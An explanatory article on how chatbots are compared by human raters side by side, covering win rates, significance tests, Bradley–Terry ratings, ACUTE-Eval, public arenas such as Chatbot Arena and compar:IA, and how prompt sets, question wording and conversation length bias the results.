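# Human evaluation of dialogue models by side-by-side comparison, and its biases

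## How human comparisons of chatbots work

A side-by-side comparison shows which of two chatbots people prefer. A human rater reads a reply or a whole conversation from each model and picks the better one or, in some studies, calls a tie. Researchers repeat this with many prompts (the user messages or opening dialogues that both models reply to), then convert the votes into a percentage or a rating. Developers use the results to decide whether a new model improves on the last one, and the results also determine how public leaderboards rank models from competing companies.

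### One comparison from start to finish

*An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) illustrates the procedure with an example. The researchers send the prompt "Is the sky blue or black?" to two models and store the replies. One model replies that the sky is black, and the other that it is blue because of an optical effect called Rayleigh scattering.

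Researchers then hide the models' names, because a rater who knew that a reply came from a well-known company might judge the company instead of the reply. The rater sees only the labels A and B. In a careful study, software randomly assigns the models' positions, so a habit of favouring the left-hand reply helps both models about equally.

Researchers then ask raters to compare the responses. Lee and colleagues had raters choose the better answer or declare a tie. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked a narrower question in one of the tests in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*: "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" Each judgment counts as one vote.

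One vote is weak evidence, since the rater may have misread the prompt or clicked at random. Lee and colleagues therefore had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cast at least three votes on each pair of replies. Most of their prompt sets held 200 prompts, so comparing two models produced about 600 votes. The raw result is the total number of votes for each model.

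### Why researchers ask people

People have to judge the replies because no program can grade open conversation for them. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether a flight-booking system booked the flight, but open conversation has no such built-in test of success, as Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*. They also doubt the obvious substitutes, how long people chat and how often they come back. Both are easy to log, but in the researchers' view they measure how habit-forming a chatbot is more than how good the conversation was.

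In the 2010s, researchers tried to evaluate chatbots automatically with scores borrowed from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, measures word overlap with a reference reply, usually one that a person wrote. It calculates the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares with a geometric mean and lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference. A reply that shares no four-word sequence with the reference, for example, therefore scores zero unless the software smooths the counts.

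Scoring a reply by its word overlap with a reference reply works tolerably for translation, where good answers resemble each other, but in conversation they often don't. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, describe a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. A chatbot's reply accepts eagerly and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Both replies are good, but they have no words in common, so the chatbot's BLEU score is 0.

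To find out how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to score replies from 1 to 5. They used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five candidate replies to each. They then computed rank correlations between the human and automatic scores, where 1 means that both put the replies in the same order and 0 means no relation. The best version of BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference reply, reached only 0.36 on Twitter, and the same version reached 0.04 on Ubuntu. None of the automatic scores they tried had a statistically significant correlation with the human scores on the Ubuntu conversations. The volunteers broadly agreed on which replies were good, with scores from two random halves of the group correlating at about 0.95, but word overlap mostly failed to reflect their judgments.

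*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that word overlap is more useful than it seemed in 2016, provided the references are numerous and good. The study took 889 prompts on which members of the public had already voted between two replies, and had several language models write reference replies. With five references per prompt, the reply with the higher BLEU score was the one the voter had preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer reply. With a single reference from a very small model, the figure fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. The method therefore needs strong reference answers, which is a problem when the model being tested may be better than those writing the references. Chang and colleagues also had to check BLEU against human votes to establish that it worked.

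### From 200 questions to public arenas

Vinyals and Le (2015) reported an early and influential side-by-side comparison in *A Neural Conversational Model*. The two Google researchers compared a neural network they had trained on film subtitles with CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based. They put 200 questions to both and asked four people which answer they preferred, with ties allowed. A question counted for one side only if at least three of the four judges agreed. The network won 97 questions, CleverBot won 60, and 20 were ties. The judges did not reach agreement on the other 23.

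Both systems were weak by today's standards. The network, for example, answered that a spider has three legs. But later studies kept the design and reused the 200 hand-written questions as a standard prompt set. Vinyals and Le were not satisfied with it, and said that finding a good, quick measure of conversational quality was an open research problem.

Later work loosened parts of the design. In ACUTE-Eval, a 2019 protocol, raters compared two whole conversations instead of two single replies. Chatbot Arena, which opened in spring 2023, dropped the fixed prompts and the hired raters. Visitors to the website type whatever they like, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and more than 3 million votes by April 2025 (*The Leaderboard Illusion*,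 2025). It is still running and is now called Arena. According to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026), it publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard.

### Scoring one model or choosing between two

The main alternative to a side-by-side choice is a Likert rating, in which a rater scores one model at a time on a short fixed scale. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) compares the two methods. In the Likert version, raters score a transcript (the written record of a whole conversation) from 1 to 5 on each of eight qualities, or score every turn within it. In the comparative version, they see two transcripts together and choose the one whose chatbot better fits the definition of the quality.

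Unlike choices, scores can show how much better one dialogue is than another, but each rater has to decide what a 4 means and stick to it, and different raters decide differently. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for pairwise choice for this reason, since picking the better of two dialogues doesn't require a consistent personal standard. Chiang and colleagues had the same concern about Arena, where nobody could hold tens of thousands of visitors to one grading scheme. Smith and colleagues found that their Likert scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because the pool of workers changed, so they had to test all four of their models at the same time to keep the scores comparable.

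*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found similar evidence outside chatbots, in an experiment on computer-generated hand gestures. Raters agreed with each other more when choosing between two clips than when scoring them, and choosing took about 25 seconds, compared with 31 for scoring. But the two methods produced only moderately similar rankings, so one can't simply replace the other.

Pairwise choice does not always detect differences better than Likert ratings do. Smith and colleagues tested this by comparing BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, with three variants of it. To make Likert scores comparable with votes, they repeatedly drew a score for each model and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher. The figures below are for the question of whom the rater would prefer to talk to, when raters judged whole human–chatbot conversations.

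| BlenderBot against | Side-by-side choice | Likert rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 77% | 58% |
| A much smaller version | 56% | 60% |
| A version without training on dialogue | 70% | 71% |

Only the first row shows a large gap. Smith and colleagues suspect that putting two conversations next to each other makes a difference in length easy to notice. That is a strength of the method only if the longer replies were better, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine that.

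Pairwise choice also has drawbacks. Ten models need ten sets of Likert scores but form 45 possible pairs. More seriously, a choice shows which reply the rater preferred but not whether either reply was good, so raters pick a winner even when both are terrible or both are excellent.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured both weaknesses in the same data. Arena's voters can choose "both are bad", which lets them judge absolute quality while comparing two models. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The rise persisted after controls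 for the prompts, the way companies served the models and changes to the website, and it also appeared when the same voter identifiers were followed over time. Among votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend in 2024. Voters had raised their standards but still ranked the models much as before, so absolute scores from 2023 and 2024 are on different scales.

But the choices alone would also have hidden the fact that people kept rejecting both answers about as often while the models improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Over the same period, the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. They suggest recording a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability for every comparison, which seems sensible because it keeps both kinds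 of information.

### Counting the votes

The usual summary of a set of side-by-side votes is the win rate, the share of decided comparisons that a model wins:

win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

This definition excludes ties, and it gives Vinyals and Le's network a win rate of 97/157, or 62%. Lee and colleagues also report a version that keeps ties in the denominator, which would give 97/177, or 55%. Including the questions on which the judges disagreed as well lowers the rate to 97/200, just under half. All three figures correctly describe the same result, so a reader needs to know how a study treated ties before comparing its percentage with another study's.

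A win rate above 50% can also be luck. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 independent votes, with no ties. If raters had no real preference, each vote would be a coin toss, and the chance of exactly k wins for A would be C(100, k)/2^100, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes go to A. Adding this up for every k from 60 to 100 gives about 0.028. The two-sided exact binomial test also counts results at least as lopsided in favour of B, which doubles the probability to about 0.057. A result is commonly called statistically significant when this probability is below 0.05, so 60 wins in 100 is not quite significant.

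One more vote for A would have lowered the probability to 0.035, but 61 wins are only slightly stronger evidence than 60. With 60 wins out of 100, A is probably ahead, but the margin is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%. If A had won 60% of 1,000 independent votes, the probability of a split at least that uneven by luck alone would be less than one in a billion.

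When three raters vote on the same two replies, their votes are not independent, because anything unusual about those replies can affect all three. 600 votes on 200 prompts therefore provide less evidence than 600 votes on 600 prompts. Vinyals and Le avoided this mistake by counting each question once. Their model won 97 questions and lost 60, and a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.004 if both systems were equally likely to win each question.

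### From wins to ratings

Win rates work for two models. With fifty, some pairs will have met thousands of times and others hardly at all, and a model that happened to face weak opponents will look better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each model a single rating, R, and tying the chance of a win to the difference between two ratings. On the scale that chess players know from the Elo system, the formula is

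P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If a model is rated 100 points above its opponent, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, the predicted win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. The 60% win rate in the earlier example corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

A computer searches for the ratings that would make the wins and losses recorded in the votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings enter the formula, so adding 100 to every rating changes nothing, and a rating has meaning only relative to the others on its list. Arena matched similar models more often because those pairs needed more votes to tell apart, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote to correct for this imbalance. Arena had earlier used Elo's method, which updates ratings one game at a time, but switched to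 fitting Bradley–Terry ratings because they have better statistical properties. According to its *FAQ*, Arena still uses Bradley–Terry, partly because it is easy to extend with factors such as the style of a reply.

The method needs fewer comparisons because it makes the strong assumption that rating differences add up. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A must be 200 points above C and should win 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Real preferences can violate this assumption. Raters might favour A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its warmth and C over A for its brevity, and no set of single ratings can represent that cycle.

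### Choices that can change the result

These calculations cannot correct for how a study produced its votes. Vinyals and Le got 97 to 60 after making several decisions that another team might reasonably have made differently, beginning with showing raters one answer at a time. A rater with the whole transcript would have noticed that the network said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, and a doctor when the question was worded slightly differently.

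The choice of prompts also mattered. General questions suited a network trained on film dialogue, and two hundred requests for computer help might have produced a different margin. The choice of outputs mattered too, because CleverBot could answer the same question differently each time and the judges compared only one set of its answers. Four other judges might have split differently. The judges were also asked which bot they preferred, which is a looser question than which one was right. In response to "What's thirty plus forty?", the network replied "Sixty?" and CleverBot replied with a question about what to discuss. Neither reply was correct, and the judges could not agree on a winner.

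## What the rater sees and is asked

Raters can judge only what they see. Vinyals and Le's judges read one answer at a time, so they missed the network's contradictions. Researchers have mainly shown raters one of four kinds of material: two replies to the same fixed opening, two finished transcripts of chats with people, two self-chats (conversations in which one model plays both speakers), or the replies of two models during a live chat. The choice can greatly change the result. In a 2022 experiment, one chatbot beat another by 93% to 7% in live chats but only by 70% to 30% when raters read transcripts.

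### Four designs

The simplest design gives both models the same prompt, or the same few lines of an existing conversation, and asks the rater which reply is better. Because both models respond to the same text, a difference in votes can't come from one model having had an easier conversation. Other teams can also use the same prompts to test a new model years later. But the rater sees only one turn. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) give the example of a model that repeats itself, which people dislike but can't detect from a single reply.

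Some chatbots also do well at first and worse later. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FFAEVAL*, ranked five English-language chatbots from conversations of several turns. They could not recover the same ranking from only the first one or two turns of each conversation, however many conversations they used. Ibrahim et al. (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for human-like behaviour such as expressing empathy, and most of the kinds they found first appeared only after several turns.

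Judging single replies can also penalise a reply whose benefit comes later. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan, and one model asks about the budget while the other writes a full itinerary. The itinerary looks more useful, even if the question would have led to a better trip. According to the blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, models tend to answer too soon because companies have trained them on ratings of single replies, given by people who never saw what a clarifying question led to.

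A rater who reads two whole transcripts side by side can see a model repeat a question, contradict itself or lose the thread. Researchers can also reuse transcripts to compare a new model with one from an older study without running the old model again. But the two conversations usually had different human partners and different topics, so a rater may prefer a conversation about hiking to one about tax just because of the topic. The rater also took no part in the conversations and doesn't know what the human partners were hoping for.

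In a self-chat, the model writes both sides of the conversation, which removes the cost of a human partner. Raters compare self-chats like any other transcripts. They can still spot repetition and contradiction, but they can't see how the model handles a person who misunderstands it, changes the subject or gets annoyed.

In a live chat, the rater writes the messages and both models reply. The rater knows what they wanted from each message, so they can tell whether a reply helped, and they can probe a weakness as soon as they suspect one. But each rater has a different conversation. Researchers also can't fairly replay the messages to a later model, because the rater wrote most of them in response to the earlier models' replies.

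### ACUTE-Eval step by step

ACUTE-Eval, a method developed by Li and colleagues at Facebook, has raters compare finished transcripts. The researchers gathered conversations between each model and a person, typically 100 per model and mostly from earlier studies. Many came from PersonaChat, a task in which two speakers each receive a short invented profile (being left-handed, say, or liking spring) and get to know each other over six to eight turns.

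Li and colleagues showed raters one conversation from model A next to one from model B. They coloured the models' lines and left the human partners' lines grey so that raters would judge the model and not the person talking to it. Below the transcripts was one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", with two possible answers and no option to call a tie. Raters were also strongly encouraged to give a short reason.

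Every rater's first comparison was a control question that paired a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak chatbot. The researchers threw out all judgements from raters who failed to prefer the human pair or who never gave a reason. Someone who clicks at random passes a single control question half the time, but Li and colleagues thought using just one was a reasonable compromise between cost and noise.

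They also limited how many judgements each rater could make. In a study with ten pairs of models, for example, the limit was ten. They showed no pair of conversations more than once and, when they had enough conversations, used each one only once. These rules keep one eccentric rater or one odd conversation from deciding the outcome. In preliminary trials, the limit on raters was important for reproducing results.

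The researchers counted the votes and applied the binomial test. To check the procedure, they also ran it with the same model on both sides and got close to a 50–50 split, as expected.

Li and colleagues used the method to compare how engaging humans and seven chatbots were. The results of the 28 pairings contained no cycles, so one ranking could represent them. Humans came first, though they beat the best chatbot in only 53% of comparisons.

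The ACUTE-Eval paper presents its method as more sensitive than Likert ratings, meaning better at detecting real differences, but its evidence is mixed. On a task in which chatbots discussed topics from Wikipedia, ACUTE-Eval found a significant difference in 8 of 10 pairings, and Likert ratings from an earlier paper found one in 6. On PersonaChat, earlier papers supplied Likert ratings of engagement for nine pairings, and five of the differences were significant. ACUTE-Eval found significant differences in only three of the nine when raters read chats with people, but in all nine when they read self-chats.

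### The wording of the question

Li and colleagues also tested 13 wordings of the question on a comparison with a fairly obvious answer, in which one conversation was between two people and the other was with a weak, repetitive chatbot. For each wording, they calculated agreement as the share of raters who gave the most common answer.

Agreement varied considerably across the four wordings of the question about how interesting the speakers were. It was highest, at 86.7%, when the question told raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and then asked who was more interesting. It was 81.5% for "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" and 70.8% for "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" It was lowest, at 69.6%, when the question asked which speaker was more boring, perhaps because some raters picked the better speaker out of habit.

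The wording of a question very probably matters, but this experiment can't establish which of the 13 wordings is best. Li and colleagues used a single handpicked pair of conversations for each task and collected about 20 judgements per question. If exactly 20 people had answered each, 69.6% and 86.7% would be about 14 people and 17. If both wordings worked equally well, the probability of a gap at least that large would be about 0.45 by Fisher's exact test (a standard test for comparing two small groups). A wording that works for telling a person from a poor chatbot may also not be the best for comparing two good chatbots. Li and colleagues acknowledge, too, that raters can agree with each other without judging what the researcher intended.

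Raters may answer different questions in much the same way. In Smith and colleagues' live chats, win rates changed little whether raters were asked to choose the reply they preferred, the one that sounded more human or the one that was more interesting. The answers did differ when the same rater saw all three questions together. Raters who marked one model's replies on all three qualities called 55% to 71% of them engaging, depending on the model, but 35% to 44% interesting. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the questions together helped raters distinguish between them.

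More recent data still show a strong overlap. In HUMAINE, a large study run by the company Prolific, participants compare two models on four qualities and then name an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five answers. Most of what participants record is one general preference, so a high score for a quality such as trustworthiness may mostly mean that they liked the model.

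### When a model talks to itself

Raters badly underrated one of the chatbots that Li and colleagues tested, Hugging Face's entry in a 2018 competition, when they judged it by self-chats. The entry had won the automatically scored part of the competition. When raters read its chats with people, it won between 43% and 55% of its comparisons against each of the six other chatbots, which put it in the middle of the field. When they read self-chats, it won only 16% to 42% and came last. Its self-chats quickly degenerated and no longer looked natural. A human partner presumably gave it something new to respond to at each turn, whereas in a self-chat its lines could get stranger as it responded to its own strange lines.

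The collapse was a flaw in the model, but not one that its users would normally encounter. The other six chatbots ranked in the same order in both tests, so self-chat still had some use. Li and colleagues recommend it for early experiments, where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. They also checked whether the models were repeating conversations from their training data. The best chatbot did so in under 1% of its exchanges and the worst in about 10%, mostly because the worst opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting.

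Self-chat can also miss things that matter only to a human partner. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, studied a chatbot that asks people to give to charity. One version planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. In an earlier study, software had rated self-chats by the planning version higher than those by the other version on sentiment and on the intention to donate. Sanders and colleagues had 30 students chat with one version or the other. The students found the planning version friendlier, in line with the self-chat scores, but were less willing to use it again.

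The researchers suspect that the planning version pushed too hard for donations. It also took five to ten seconds to write each reply, and the students rated its speed lower. A self-chat transcript doesn't show waiting time or a user's annoyance. But the study was small, with 14 students per group after the researchers removed outliers. They also tested 19 questions at the 5% level, so about one would come out significant by chance even if the versions were identical.

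Developers now often have a second language model play the user, with instructions about who the user is and what they want. This avoids having a model answer itself, but simulated users still differ from real ones. In one comparison that *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes, real users wrote shorter and more fragmented sentences than simulated ones, were less careful with grammar, expressed more emotion and changed direction more unexpectedly.

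### Five methods on three pairs of models

Smith and colleagues tested all the main designs on three pairs of models, each made up of BlenderBot and a variant: one with no minimum reply length (the length pair), one that was much smaller (the size pair) and one not trained on dialogue (the fine-tuning pair).

In their live method, a worker played a character described in two sentences. The conversation opened with a fixed "Hi!", and the worker and the chatbot then took six turns each. At each of the chatbot's turns, the worker saw one reply from each model, in random order, picked the better one and wrote why. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, so the worker seemed to be talking to one partner.

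Two other methods used the ACUTE-Eval procedure, one with transcripts of chats between people and models and the other with self-chats. In the remaining two, a worker chatted with a single model, marked each reply as it came, and scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate on the preference question. For the single-model methods, the win rate again comes from comparing randomly drawn marks or scores.

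| Method | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat, choice at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Two transcripts of chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| One model, every reply marked | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| One model, whole conversation scored | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method gave the highest win rate for all three pairs. For the length pair, the three side-by-side methods gave 74% to 82%, and the single-model methods gave 55% to 58%. For the fine-tuning pair, live chat gave by far the highest win rate. The gap was even wider when raters were asked which chatbot sounded more human, with 93% in live chats and 54% on transcripts of chats with people. For the size pair, scoring whole conversations one at a time gave the highest win rate, though all the differences were small.

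Smith and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the fine-tuning result. The version without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context. Such replies are obvious to someone who has just asked a question, but easier to overlook for someone reading a stranger's conversation. Consistent with this, workers who chose BlenderBot in the live chats often used words such as "follows", "responds" and "contradicts" in their written reasons.

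The 93% also owes something to how the researchers counted. They gave each conversation to the model that had won more of its turns, and calculated the share of conversations that BlenderBot won. If they had simply averaged the choices over all turns, the figure would have been 80%. For the length pair it would have been 63% instead of 74%. Counting by conversation makes a steady advantage look larger. Suppose a model has an 82% chance of winning each of five turns, independently of the others. The chance that it wins at least three of them is

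0.82^5 + 5 × 0.82^4 × 0.18 + 10 × 0.82^3 × 0.18^2 ≈ 0.96

so a model that wins 82% of turns would win about 96% of conversations. A vote on two transcripts is also a vote on whole conversations, which makes 93% and 70% a fairer comparison than it might seem, but a reader should not set 93% next to another study's average over single replies. Counting by conversation also made the results less stable. Smith and colleagues split the votes into blocks of 45 minutes of work and measured how much the win rate varied between them. For the size pair, the standard deviation rose from 8 percentage points to 24.

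The researchers also left out the first turn, which BlenderBot won only 26% of the time against its smaller version, apparently because it was less likely to answer "Hi!" with a greeting. They had a reason to leave it out, since greetings reveal little about a chatbot, but choosing the turns that separated the models most widely gave the turn-by-turn methods an advantage. Still, only a method that records every turn could have shown where in the conversation the difference arose.

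The samples were also small. The live method collected an average of 231 choices for each pair and question, typically six per conversation, so a win rate counted by conversation is based on about 39 conversations. With that many, the 95% margin of error for a result near 50% is about ±16 percentage points. The difference between 93% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance, but the figures for the size pair, from 49% to 60%, give little reason to rank the methods.

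### Labour

The live method took an average of 5.73 hours of workers' time per question for each pair of models, and comparing transcripts took 6.03 hours. The single-model methods took 4.39 hours per model, covering all three questions and both kinds of rating. Comparing three pairs on three questions would take nine rounds of a side-by-side method, or about 52 hours with live chats and 54 hours with transcripts, while rating the four models singly would take about 18 hours. But single-model rating yielded only 68 final scores per model on average, and it largely missed the difference in the length pair.

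Researchers need fewer conversations between people and models if they reuse each one in several comparisons. Twenty conversations from each of two models give 20 × 20 = 400 different pairs, so 40 conversations are enough for 400 votes. But the votes still cover only those 40 conversations, which may not be typical of either model.

Smith and colleagues also tried combining the two methods, with one live vote for every five votes on self-chats. On preference, the combination gave 80% for the length pair, 54% for the size pair and 69% for the fine-tuning pair. It kept most of the self-chats' advantage on length but recovered little of the live method's advantage on fine-tuning.

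### What counts as a sensitive method

Smith and colleagues treated a higher win rate for BlenderBot as a sign of a more sensitive method, which makes sense only if BlenderBot really was better. Few people would doubt that for the fine-tuning pair, but an earlier comparison of self-chats found no significant difference between BlenderBot and its smaller version. If those two were equally good to talk to, the live method's 49% was correct and the 60% from whole-conversation scores was an error. The high figures for the length pair raise the same doubt.

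In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) compared methods without assuming a winner. They decided in advance what difference was worth detecting, then calculated how many turns each method needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. Workers chatted live with small models built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one version workers had to pick one of two replies, and in another they could approve both or neither.

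The forced choice needed 196 turns and the free choice 667, but part of this saving arises because the two figures are for detecting gaps of different sizes between the models. A binomial test needs roughly 196 turns to tell a 60–40 split from an even one, a gap of 20 points, while the 667 turns were for detecting a gap of 10 points.

Forcing a choice also made one close pair look further apart. Workers who had to choose split 62% to 38%, a significant difference. In one of the free-choice tests, workers approved one model's replies 57% of the time and the other's 51%, a difference that was not significant. They approved both replies in 14% of turns and neither in 6%, which a forced choice would not have shown.

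Rating one model at a time did worst in this experiment. Workers approved 83% to 94% of replies, and the smallest model ranked first, although it had lost 39% to 61% to a larger model from the same family in a forced-choice comparison. Liu, Lange and colleagues suspect that some workers approved everything. When workers see only one reply at a time, a high approval rate could mean either that the model is good or that the workers are careless.

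### The weight of the last turns

Workers who score a conversation at the end may be influenced most by how it ended. Smith and colleagues checked this using workers who had also marked each reply during the conversation. They used a regression to estimate how strongly the marks for each turn related to the final score, after accounting for the other turns. The relationship was generally stronger for later turns.

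Psychologists call this a recency effect, and have found it to be stronger when people judge immediately, while the last items are still fresh, as these workers did. But the pattern could also have a cause other than forgetting. Repetition, for example, gets worse as a conversation goes on, so it could lower both the later marks and the final score even if a worker remembered everything.

A study could separate the two by showing different raters the same good and bad replies in different orders. Until someone runs that study, a final score is best read as an impression that gives more weight to the end of the chat, not as an average of its turns. Asking raters to choose at every turn avoids this problem, but gives a routine exchange as much weight as one that ruined the conversation.

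### How live arenas work now

Public arenas use the live design with volunteers, who choose their own topics and decide when to stop. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, a visitor can vote right after the first two replies or continue talking with the same two models until they vote. The site then reveals the models' names and selects new models for the next reply.

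The models change even if the visitor stays in the same chat, and Arena warns that the earlier conversation may not carry over. A chat that looks continuous can therefore be several short comparisons. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", a much looser question than those in laboratory studies. One visitor may vote for accuracy and another for friendliness, and their votes look the same. This suits a site meant to measure general appeal, but it makes it hard to tell why an answer won.

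The site's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that publicly available models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. Arena also tests unreleased models for companies, so at least one model in every contest must be publicly available. A model joins the leaderboard once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, for a mainly French-speaking public. It opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors can react to a single message or vote on the whole conversation. The leaderboard combines both kinds of judgment into a single rating, although Smith and colleagues' results suggest that they can differ considerably. After the vote, the site shows an estimate of how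 much energy the replies used.

The way a site pairs its models also affects how well hiding their names works. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,293 decisive votes from French conversations on compar:IA. About 72% came from random pairs, but in 19% the visitor had chosen the two models and could narrow down which one wrote each reply, even with the names hidden. A few visitors also reacted decisively more than once in the same conversation. The analysis kept only the last reaction, which sensibly counts each conversation once but favours whichever model was ahead at the end.

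### Keeping two conversations comparable

Live comparison is harder when a chat goes beyond one turn, because a rater who talks to two models separately soon ends up in two different conversations. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes one model that gives a brief factual answer and another that gives a long tutorial. The rater would naturally ask each a different follow-up question, and after a few turns the models would have different tasks. The rater's preference might then reflect which conversation happened to be more interesting.

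HUMAINE, designed by Petrova and colleagues, addresses this by sending every message to both models at once and requiring at least three turns. Both models therefore receive identical user messages, so neither gets easier questions.

The models' sides of the conversation still differ, so a user's message can fit one better than another. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks three chatbots who their favourite singer is. One names Michael Jackson, another prefers Japanese pop and the third has no favourite. The user then asks all three why they love Michael Jackson. Only the first chatbot can answer naturally, and the other two seem confused because the question doesn't fit their earlier answers. Ma and colleagues call this cascading bias, because a model that loses the first turn is more likely to lose the next.

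Their remedy is a shared history. After each turn, the user picks the best reply, and every chatbot continues as if it had written that reply itself. Smith and colleagues' live method does the same with two models. Ma and colleagues ranked five Chinese chatbots with and without a shared history. The ranking matched the order from conventional human scores exactly when the history was shared, but the rank correlation fell to 0.6 when the histories were separate, which means that two of the ten pairs of chatbots were in the wrong order. The test was small, but the difference was in the expected direction.

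Ma and colleagues also found that without a shared history, the chatbot chosen in the first turn was significantly more likely to win later turns. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a better chatbot would win both early and late turns anyway. Liu, Lange and colleagues studied chats with a shared history and found no consistent advantage for the model that had won the previous turn.

Sharing one history also saves time because the rater follows only one conversation. In Ma and colleagues' English experiment, raters took about 250 minutes to judge 2,000 replies from five chatbots together, compared with about 665 minutes in an imitation of Chatbot Arena, where they followed two conversations at once.

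But a shared history hides some of the faults that make long conversations worth studying, because each model continues from a mixture of its own replies and the other model's. If a chatbot says that it has two children after the conversation has established that it has none, the rater can see the contradiction, but can't tell whether the chatbot would have contradicted itself, or kept asking the same question, over ten turns of its own.

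## How the choice of prompts affects the result

Two models can swap places when researchers change the prompts, even if every rater judges exactly as before. Suppose that model A wins 70% of comparisons on requests for advice and 40% on factual questions, with no ties. Its overall win rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers include:

Half advice, half factual: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

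20% advice, 80% factual: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

Model A wins on the first mix and loses on the second, although no rater has changed their mind. Both figures are correct, because the two mixes represent different uses. A prompt set is a sample from some intended use, much as the people in an opinion poll are a sample of voters. A company whose customers mostly ask factual questions should use the second figure, 46%.

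Researchers also want prompts that show differences between models, and this can conflict with representing real use. People often greet a chatbot, so a representative set should contain greetings, but almost any model can answer a greeting, and the votes reveal little about which model is better. A difficult puzzle may show a difference between two models right away, even though few people would send it.

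The mix of prompts affects the result only if the models' relative strengths vary from one kind of prompt to another. They don't always. For example, researchers have found nearly the same ranking whether people chose their topics freely or had to discuss a prescribed one.

### Two chatbots on five prompt sets

Lee and colleagues compared ten chatbots on five prompt sets. They used the multi-turn set only for chatbots that could take earlier turns into account. The table shows the votes for two of the strongest chatbots, BlenderBot and Microsoft's DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit discussions.

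| Prompt set | BlenderBot | DialoGPT | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hand-written questions from Vinyals and Le | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 200 turns from chats between people and a chatbot | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| 200 random Twitter messages | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 1,000 lines of film dialogue | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 200 three-turn excerpts from conversations for learners of English | 79% | 10% | 11% |

When the researchers ranked the chatbots by how many opponents each had beaten, BlenderBot came first on the hand-written questions, and DialoGPT did best on most of the other single-turn sets. This is weak evidence that the choice of prompts changed which chatbot was better, since none of the four single-turn differences between the two was statistically significant. BlenderBot's rank on the hand-written questions also depended on the scoring method. It won most of its comparisons narrowly, so it fell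 to fifth of ten entries (two of them human) under Bradley–Terry ratings, which take the margins into account.

On the multi-turn prompts, BlenderBot won by 79% to 10%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its better use of the conversation history. A researcher using only the single-turn sets would have judged the two chatbots about equal.

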